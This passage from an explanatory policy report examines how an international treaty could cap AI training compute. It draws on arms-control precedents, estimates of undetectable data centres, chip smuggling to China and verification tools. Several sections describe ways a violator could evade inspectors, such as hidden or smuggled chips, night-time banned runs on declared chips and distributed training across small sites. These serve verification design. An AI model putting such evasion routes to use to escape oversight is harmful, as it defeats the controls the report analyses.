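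This is a good defence of a reporting rule, because catching a harmless model leads only to some paperwork and testing. It is a weaker defence of a treaty that bans every run above a ceiling and leaves smaller runs alone, because no evaluation follows to correct a mistake. MIRI's agreement partly deals with this by monitoring runs that use at least a hundredth of the ceiling.

Recent events mostly support Hooker on the current thresholds. Anthropic once backed California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point, but IT之家 reports that McCandlish now says it misses some capable models and left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If the compute needed for a given capability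 falls threefold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of progress, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would also need revising before long.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute are also unreliable. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4, from 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but labels the figure speculative. It projected that about 30 models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, which looks high if most of Anthropic's models stayed below that level. A regulator that relied on such figures could easily misjudge whether a model exceeds a compute threshold.

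Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare pretraining loss instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that it tracks the underlying progress of AI better than the many techniques built on top. He proposes that each developer promise not to go below a certain loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would not need revising as pretraining methods improve, since a more efficient developer would reach it sooner.

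In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, but pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Ivanov used 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much this matters. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the open-weight trend. If the same is true of closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

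### Compute spent on using a model

Some of that remaining progress comes from compute used when people run a model, which doesn't count towards the size of the training run. A model can reason for longer before it answers, try a problem many times, or work as a group of agents that check one another.

An attacker with a weaker model can make up for it by running the model more. If a model finds a working attack in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 300 give 95%. This works when the attacker can quickly tell success from failure, as when testing whether a program breaks into a browser. It works much less well in biology, where each test may take weeks in a laboratory.

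Developers can also use the compute that runs models to produce training data. They can run a model for a long time on hard problems, keep the best solutions, and train the next model on them. If a treaty counts only the final training, most of the computation happens outside its limit. Negotiators could also count the compute used to produce the training data, but inspectors would then have to trace where the data came from.

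Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6 times, because newer chips have better memory and connections as well as faster arithmetic. A ceiling on training leaves all of that capacity free to run existing models. A limit on chips outside monitored sites restricts that use, but only if inspectors can find the chips.

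## How much cheating arms control treaties can tolerate

No inspection system is likely to find every chip, so a treaty on AI compute would have to work even with some chips undetected. Earlier treaties faced the same problem with missiles, plutonium and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Their negotiators had to decide how many countries must join before the rules take effect, and how large a violation inspectors must be able to catch.

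### How many countries must join first

A country that gives up something valuable before its rivals do may only hurt itself. Many treaties therefore have an entry rule, which delays everyone's obligations until enough countries have ratified the treaty (formally agreed to follow it).

| Treaty | Entry rule | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
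| Nuclear test ban treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not yet |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Ballast Water Convention | 30 states with 35% of the world's merchant shipping tonnage | February 2004 | September 2017 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |

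The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its rule for entering into force, UNEP's *Article 16*, counted how much of these chemicals the ratifying countries consumed as well as how many countries had ratified, so countries that hardly used them could not bring the treaty into force on their own. According to a note in the treaty text on Qanoon.om, enough countries had ratified by 1 January 1989, the earliest date the rule allowed.

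A share rule can still give one country a veto. The United States produced about 36% of the emissions that counted towards Kyoto's threshold, and Russia about 17%. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the other industrialised countries had 64%, but without Russia they had only 47%, which was below the threshold. Russia could therefore decide alone whether the protocol took effect, and it ratified only after the European Union agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

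A treaty can meet its threshold for taking effect without solving the problem. Kyoto set no emission limits for developing countries, including China, whose emissions were growing fast. The Paris Agreement took effect in under a year, partly because each country sets its own target. Its threshold applies only at the start, so the agreement stayed in force when the United States left.

The Ballast Water Convention, which stops ships from carrying invasive species in the water that balances them, has the lowest threshold of the five. It can work with limited membership because members apply its rules to every ship that enters their ports, including the many ships from countries that have not joined.

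The test ban treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists these states, which all had nuclear power or research reactors when countries negotiated the treaty. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty still lacks ratification from nine of the 44: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

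The list prevents the treaty from entering into force without the countries that matter most, but it also gives each of them a veto. The ban has had some effect anyway. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea openly carried out a nuclear test explosion.

The Montreal Protocol's share rule would work badly for AI. The United States has received about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, so it could meet a two-thirds threshold alone, and any ten other countries would make up the required eleven. China has received about 10%, so its membership would be essential only if the threshold were above 90%. Negotiators who want both countries in from the start would do better to name them in the treaty as required members. This would formalize the veto that both countries already have in practice.

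### How Montreal changed the incentive to join

The Montreal Protocol also penalized countries that stayed outside it by restricting their trade with members. The original trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object to the list had to stop importing the products from non-members. Later amendments extended the bans to newly controlled chemicals.

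Duncan Brack points out that these rules exempted non-members that could show they were complying. The rules were meant to persuade countries to join and to stop production from moving to those that did not. Negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more.

The incentive grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves S a year by ignoring the protocol and would lose L a year if all its trading partners banned its goods. If members account for a share c of the trade at risk, the country gains by joining when:

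**c × L > S**

If a country saves $10 million by ignoring the protocol but would lose $30 million under a full trade ban, it should join once the partners that account for a third of that trade have joined. The two-thirds entry rule therefore helped the trade limits work, because they applied only after countries with a large part of the market had joined. South Korea, a major exporter of refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, and every other country eventually joined too.

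MIRI and Belfield would use access to chips in much the same way. But ozone damage accumulates, so a country that joined five years late did only five years' harm. With a weakest-link danger, a country might cause the catastrophe before the trade limits persuaded it to join. A government that expects decisive power from advanced AI may also think S is larger than any possible L.

### The IAEA's significant quantity

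The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures diversion against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in processing. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235).

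The IAEA also sets timeliness goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. These goals depend on the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
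| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These figures are compromises. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and a country that diverted plutonium metal could finish the bomb parts weeks before the one-month deadline for detecting the diversion.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the accounting works. Each site gives the agency an itemised list of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. For a given period, the missing amount is:

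**missing = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

Small measurement errors at a large plant can hide a lot of missing material. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and surprise visits.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspections have caught serious violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits them with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovering secret Iranian enrichment sites in the early 2000s, though an Iranian opposition group had publicly revealed the main enrichment site before inspectors visited it. Detection led to sanctions on North Korea but did not stop it from building nuclear weapons.

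### Nitze's test

In 1988 the US Senate held hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Paul Nitze, who advised President Ronald Reagan on arms control, told the hearings that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the Soviet Union any benefit from it.

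By this test, a treaty can tolerate a good deal of cheating when both sides keep large arsenals. The 1991 START treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. A hundred hidden warheads would have added less than 2% to that limit, not nearly enough to stop the other side from retaliating.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the two countries declared the numbers, types and locations of their weapons, then checked each other's declarations with satellites and inspections. They also tracked missile tests by radar. These methods might have missed a few missiles, but they would probably have revealed a force large enough to matter.

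There was eventually a serious violation of the missile treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but did not leave the treaty until 2019. It could respond this slowly because the missile did not threaten its ability to retaliate.

If both sides had instead agreed to destroy every nuclear weapon, a hundred hidden warheads would have given the cheater a monopoly. A treaty that permits fewer weapons can tolerate less cheating. Small violations can also accumulate, so in 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations, even if none was immediately dangerous.

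Experts can estimate the risk that inspectors would miss cheating, but governments decide how much of that risk to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 negotiations for a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

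### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then greatly expanded its own secret programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and included work on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

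In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation, but experts disagreed about the evidence, and the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

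The convention failed every part of Nitze's test. The violation was militarily significant, conclusive evidence took more than a decade to emerge, and other countries had no agreed way to stop it. Inspectors would have helped, but Daley explains that biology is hard to inspect because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may contain legitimate trade secrets. Inspectors also can't use a "significant quantity" as a threshold for a pathogen, since a small sample can grow into tonnes.

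A trained AI model is similar, because one stolen or hidden copy can become thousands. But training it takes a lot of hardware, so AI is easier to inspect than biology until the training ends. The Soviet case also suggests caution about relying on insiders to report violations, since Biopreparat kept most of its secrets for over 15 years despite its size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews but says that their effectiveness is unclear. It would depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

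### A significant quantity of compute

For AI, a significant quantity could be the number of chips needed to train a dangerous system before anyone could stop the training. No proposal has an agreed figure like the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, but several include a rough equivalent.

Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the IAEA's. It covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They chose this scale to match near-frontier development without including consumer hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might be secretly combined for one large run, so even relatively small data centres may need monitoring.

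Other proposals set limits in FLOP per second. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* would require a license for computing above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and *Keep the Future Human* above 10¹⁸. These are the peak speeds of about 100 and 1,000 H100s. Both limits are well above the 16-chip limit in MIRI's agreement and in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The drafters call their thresholds guesses that need further study.

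Krawec considers 24 of the IAEA's tools and suggests an AI version of the material list, in which data centres would confidentially report all their hardware. She rates this as hardly feasible now, because no international body could demand the reports. She does not propose a significant quantity.

The conversion time for compute is roughly the length of the training run. The table shows how long training would take on different numbers of hidden H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, assuming they could work together efficiently.

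| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 10²⁶ FLOP (more than most Claude models of 2026) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 months |

Nitze's test then gives a limit on hidden compute:

**tolerable number of chips = size of dangerous run ÷ (useful speed per chip × time to detect and respond)**

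Suppose a dangerous run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and governments need 180 days to detect and stop it. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, governments can tolerate about 16,000 uncovered H100-equivalents, or 0.08% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. If governments could detect and stop the run in 60 days, they could tolerate about 48,000, so a faster response can make up for some missing coverage. These limits depend on how much compute a dangerous run takes, which nobody can estimate with confidence.

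### How much time a response would have

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the idea to a pause between two rival countries. In the main example, the leader is six months ahead when both stop improving their models. If the follower secretly resumes at once, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, rather than six, because it can no longer learn from the leader's new work. The leader has to detect the violation and restart its own development within that time.

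The time inspectors have to detect cheating shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both sides comply, because Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. Inspectors who take ten months to notice cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. If the treaty also limited new chips, the time would shrink more slowly.

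Gan also calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. At the start, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching the follower in time to deter it, because a caught cheater loses the gains from cooperation and returns to an open race. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is 3.5 times the most that either country in the example would pay for.

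As the time to respond shrinks, even basic deterrence becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, well short of the five-year pause in Plan A. Gan's values for what each country gains or loses are illustrative, so the exact dates mean little. A more important limitation is that responding to cheating by restarting development may restore the balance of power, but it also restarts the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

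For a harm that anyone could cause, governments would have to stop the violator's training run, for example by cutting off its power or seizing the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify what response would follow detection or what would make it a deterrent. Daley wants the parties to agree on the consequences in advance, starting with closer inspections or the loss of market access. He also wants monitoring during training, because a regime that discovers a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

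*AI breakout time*, a LessWrong post from September 2026, proposes setting the limit so that there is time to respond to cheating. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. A pause on AI would aim to keep everyone two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, so that even if that estimate was badly wrong, they would probably still be at least one year away. Governments could lengthen the time by allowing fewer chips or weaker models. The post estimates that AI is only one or two years from being able to improve itself without human help, so governments would have to get rid of some existing models.

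Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips for much the same reason that START could tolerate some hidden warheads. Both countries would keep far more compute in monitored data centres than a secret project could have. This protects against a secret project that tries to seize power, but less against one that loses control of its own system, because that project could do harm without overtaking anyone first.

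### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Few civilian sites have a good reason to hold plutonium metal, so finding an undeclared stock of it is strong evidence of a violation. Finding 16,000 AI chips is much weaker evidence, because they have many legitimate uses. Daley points out that inspectors need data to tell one use from another, and that the same data could reveal a laboratory's methods or which sites support military work. If a government withholds data to protect those secrets, its rival has more reason to suspect cheating and demands more access.

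A violator could also use declared chips for a banned run at night and return them to ordinary work before the next inspection. Inspectors who only counted chips would find nothing missing, so they would have to account for chip-hours too. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise. If a country had 2 million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for their use to within 1%, the error over 100 days could hide a run of about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seventy times MIRI's ceiling.

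AI development can also speed itself up. *AI breakout time* observes that a model halfway to a dangerous capability can help researchers build the next one, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not help a country enrich the rest. Estimates of conversion time based on past training runs may therefore be too long.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, and the IAEA has used the same significant quantity for decades, but the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall threefold a year. At that rate, the number of chips a treaty could tolerate in the earlier example would fall from 16,000 to about 1,800 in two years. If the limit stayed at 16,000, governments would have to detect and stop a violation in 20 days instead of 180. Belfield concedes that the case for his nuclear-style institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

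*AI breakout time* proposes letting the pause authority lower the limits whenever better methods leaked, and even order companies to destroy previously legal models. This would keep the response time from shrinking, but each cut would take something valuable from countries that had followed the rules. A government that thought the new limit unfair could refuse to accept it or leave the treaty.

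## How much AI compute could go undetected

A limit on uncovered chips works only if inspectors can find the sites that exceed it. They can probably find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. That threshold is below the 16,000 that governments could tolerate in the earlier example, but more than 600 times the 16 that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored.

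### Three jobs for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any amount of compute large enough to break the agreement. Inspectors therefore have to keep monitored chips within the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that their owners have not declared.

Chips in a monitored site are relatively easy to control because inspectors know where they are. Inspectors can film the chips, measure the power they use and the data they exchange, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If doubts remain, they can cut the power to the whole site. A lower limit brings more sites under the rules and makes monitoring more expensive, but it does not make any single chip harder to monitor.

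New chips come from so few factories and packaging plants that inspectors could track every chip from the production line to a monitored data centre. Governments could halt production at any plant where inspectors could not do this. If the limit became very low, someone might make enough chips in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so hidden data centres would become a problem first.

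Finding undeclared chips gets much harder as the limit falls, because smaller sites show fewer outward signs and look more like ordinary buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated in 2023 that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than that, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 MW, enough for 100 H100-equivalents. Millions of American businesses unrelated to AI also draw that much power.

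If inspectors track new chips reliably, they have to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement, because the hidden stock cannot grow afterwards. But existing proposals concentrate on sites that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found 15 kinds of measure for keeping monitored chips within the rules, 11 for tracking new chips and only eight for finding hidden ones.

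### What an undetected site could do

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They think nobody can rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000, although hiding the larger number would be difficult. The table shows each size as a share of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and how much training a site of that size could do in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

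| H100-equivalents at the site | Share of world stock | Approximate power | FLOP in 100 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0005% | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ | A third of MIRI's ceiling |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | More than GPT-4 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | More than most Claude models of 2026 |

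The FLOP figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, but most frontier training runs probably use the faster 8-bit kind, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so the true figures may be twice as high. With 8-bit arithmetic, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could do about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one with 100,000 could do more than it took to train Grok 4.

These shares are already too high because the world's stock of AI chips is growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). By the end of 2026 the world's stock will have more than doubled, so 10,000 H100-equivalents will be less than 0.025% of it.

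### What the detection limits rest on

The lower limit of 10,000 rests mainly on one study of satellite images. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognises data centres in such images. In his test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. A plausible reason is that AI chips give off a lot of heat, so a 10 MW site needs far more cooling equipment than most buildings of its size. But four sites are a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may also have secret capabilities.

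The range for concealed sites rests on even less evidence. Nobody has published a test in which one team hides a data centre and another looks for it. Koopmanschap and Barten call the subject under-investigated, so their figure of 100,000 is better read as a rough judgement than a measured limit.

Satellite detection depends on a site's heat and size, so the number of chips that could fit below the detection limit rises as chips become more efficient. The change has been modest so far. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, now has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI. At the same ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

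### How much outsiders have already found

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI, a research group with no government powers, estimated that it had located 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Its count now covers 99 sites. An earlier Epoch AI count, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten in July 2026, had located sites holding about 15% of the world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

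The located share tripled largely because Epoch AI studied more sites, so much of the remaining 54% is probably compute that nobody has looked for yet. Epoch AI prioritises large data centres, and most of those it covers are in the United States. It expects to have missed many sites below 100 MW, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites of 10 MW detectable.

But this record is a poor guide to how well anyone could find a secret site. Epoch AI usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a building permit, then uses satellite images to find the building and estimate its size. It discovered some of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi after the *New York Times* reported on them. Recognising a data centre in a named county is much easier than searching a whole country for one that nobody has mentioned.

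### Why untraced compute is not the same as hidden compute

More of the world's compute has a known owner than a known location. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to Chinese companies as a group and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Chips are untraced if Epoch AI cannot name their owner from public information. But the companies that sold the chips usually know who bought them, and a government could demand their records. Some of the chips may not have reached a data centre yet, because Epoch AI explains that designers sometimes deliver them first to firms that build servers.

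Data errors can also look like missing chips. When Epoch AI counted some of Oracle's chips twice, the extra million H100-equivalents appeared in the untraced category, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace most of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents could do about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times the highest proposed treaty ceiling. But the untraced chips probably belong to many owners, and anyone who wanted to use them together would first have to acquire them.

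A government could also run a secret project on chips belonging to a well-known company, and Epoch AI would still count those chips as traced. Inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for, even when they know who bought them.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling to China is the best evidence of how many chips can disappear despite a government's efforts to control them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled by the end of 2025 (90% range), with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock.

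Epoch AI estimated the amount of compute diverted to China in two ways and combined the results. Using court cases and press reports, it first added up the chips that sellers or middlemen had allegedly diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the diverted compute, most likely about a quarter. This gave a median of 530,000. The other method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might have sold, and gave 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend heavily on guesses about what investigators and journalists missed.

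An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the largest American smuggling case, servers worth $2.5 billion contained about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000. Some of these chips may also appear in the court cases, so the gap supports Epoch AI's estimate but does not necessarily add to it.

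Even a single case can be hard to settle. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The missing chips account for about 111,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. If Nvidia is right, the list's total falls by more than a third, although Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing.

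Grunewald thinks that smuggled chips, together with chips abroad that Chinese companies rent and use remotely, probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The owners of the rented chips can say where they are, so these chips are not hidden the way smuggled ones are. But inspectors who counted only the chips inside China would miss them.

If one developer had all 660,000 H100-equivalents, it could do about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the highest proposed ceiling. Those chips are a small share of the world's compute, at 3%, and Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

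The smuggled chips are hidden mainly from the United States. Selling them is legal in China, and reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 sellers on online marketplaces in 2024. If China joined an agreement, its government could probably find many of these chips, so the main uncertainty would be whether it declared them all.

### Which checks are ready

Under an agreement, each country would normally begin by declaring its chips and data centres. Baker and colleagues divide the checking that follows into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that owners have described their declared work truthfully and that any safety tests are genuine. They also have to check for undeclared work, either at known data centres or on secret chips.

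Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks and think each could eventually verify compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use and similar signals. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. The table combines these layers with methods that Scher and Thiergart describe.

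| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and physical inspections | Declared chips that have gone missing | Possible at once, if countries grant access |
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that never reach a monitored site | Inspectors could start at the factories, but governments have to set up the system |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | In use now, but weak for small sites |
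| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | In use now, but hard for other countries to check |
| Chips that report their own location | Chips that have moved | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Secure devices attached to existing chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Under two years for one version |
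| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Unexplained computation at a known site | Needs research and trusted computers |
| Security features inside chips | Almost anything a chip does | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |

Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research and development. The main exception among the technical methods is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, which could record the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In November 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Two years have now passed, and Koopmanschap and Barten still consider it an open question whether such devices can cover every case. Baker and colleagues give no overall timetable, but warn that people will probably be able to get around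 the technical layers until there is substantial progress.

Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but an external connection too slow for joining a large training run, though fast enough to answer users' questions. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see anyone's code.

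Outside measurements are much less precise. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment, and about 80% of the time its estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the actual power. That is precise enough to expose a grossly false declaration. But even a 10% error at Colossus 2 amounts to almost 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think someone might conceal. Satellite images can help inspectors decide which sites to visit, but they cannot replace counting the chips.

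Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. This disagreement matters because most of the technical layers only work on chips that inspectors already know about. To find a secret site, inspectors would have to rely much more on people, satellites and sales records.

### Whether the checks would be enough

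Optimists point out that a large AI project is hard to keep secret because it needs chips from a few factories, a lot of electricity and many skilled staff. Electricity figures can suggest that chips have been moved even when nobody knows where they went. Grunewald describes a company in Bangkok that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 MW, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total, so it is doubtful that all of them stayed there.

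A large staff also increases the chance that somebody will report a secret site. If each person independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a site with 200 staff would have a 98% chance of being exposed that year, and a site with ten staff would have an 18% chance. In practice, employees' decisions are not independent, because a government can frighten or persuade all of them at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme kept most of its secrets despite its size.

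Pessimists reply that a violator may not need one large site, because distributed training lets several small ones share a run. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason to track chips instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Tracking works well for new chips, which inspectors can register at the factory, but not for the millions that companies have already sold. Many older chips also lack the security features that would make remote monitoring reliable.

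The optimists' case is stronger when the compute limit is higher. To exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, a violator would need about 290,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as the largest site in Koopmanschap and Barten's uncertain range. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing a project of that size in one place. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29,000, which a violator might be able to hide. Reaching MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take only 290, far too few for satellites or power records to reveal, so an agreement with that ceiling would have to rely almost entirely on chip records, honest declarations and informants.

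Plan A predicts that the two governments will locate 98.5% of existing chips. If the total is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000, just enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if one project had them all. The governments would have to locate 99.95% to leave no more than 10,000 unlocated.

Both sides have reason to want tracking to begin even before governments agree on any limit. Every chip that companies sell before tracking begins adds to the stock that inspectors will later have to find. Nvidia alone is likely to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 3% of them go missing, that will be another 690,000, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of the total smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

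## How developers outside the norm affect those inside it

Even if inspectors find every large data centre, some developers may openly refuse to follow a safety norm. Apart from any harm their systems do, their progress makes the norm harder for others to follow. A company that slows down to run more tests may lose customers and staff to one that does not, so every outsider gives members a reason to leave. But outsiders also learn from the methods that leading developers publish and the models they sell. When the leading developers slow down, outsiders have less to copy and may slow down too.

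### Racing to the Precipice

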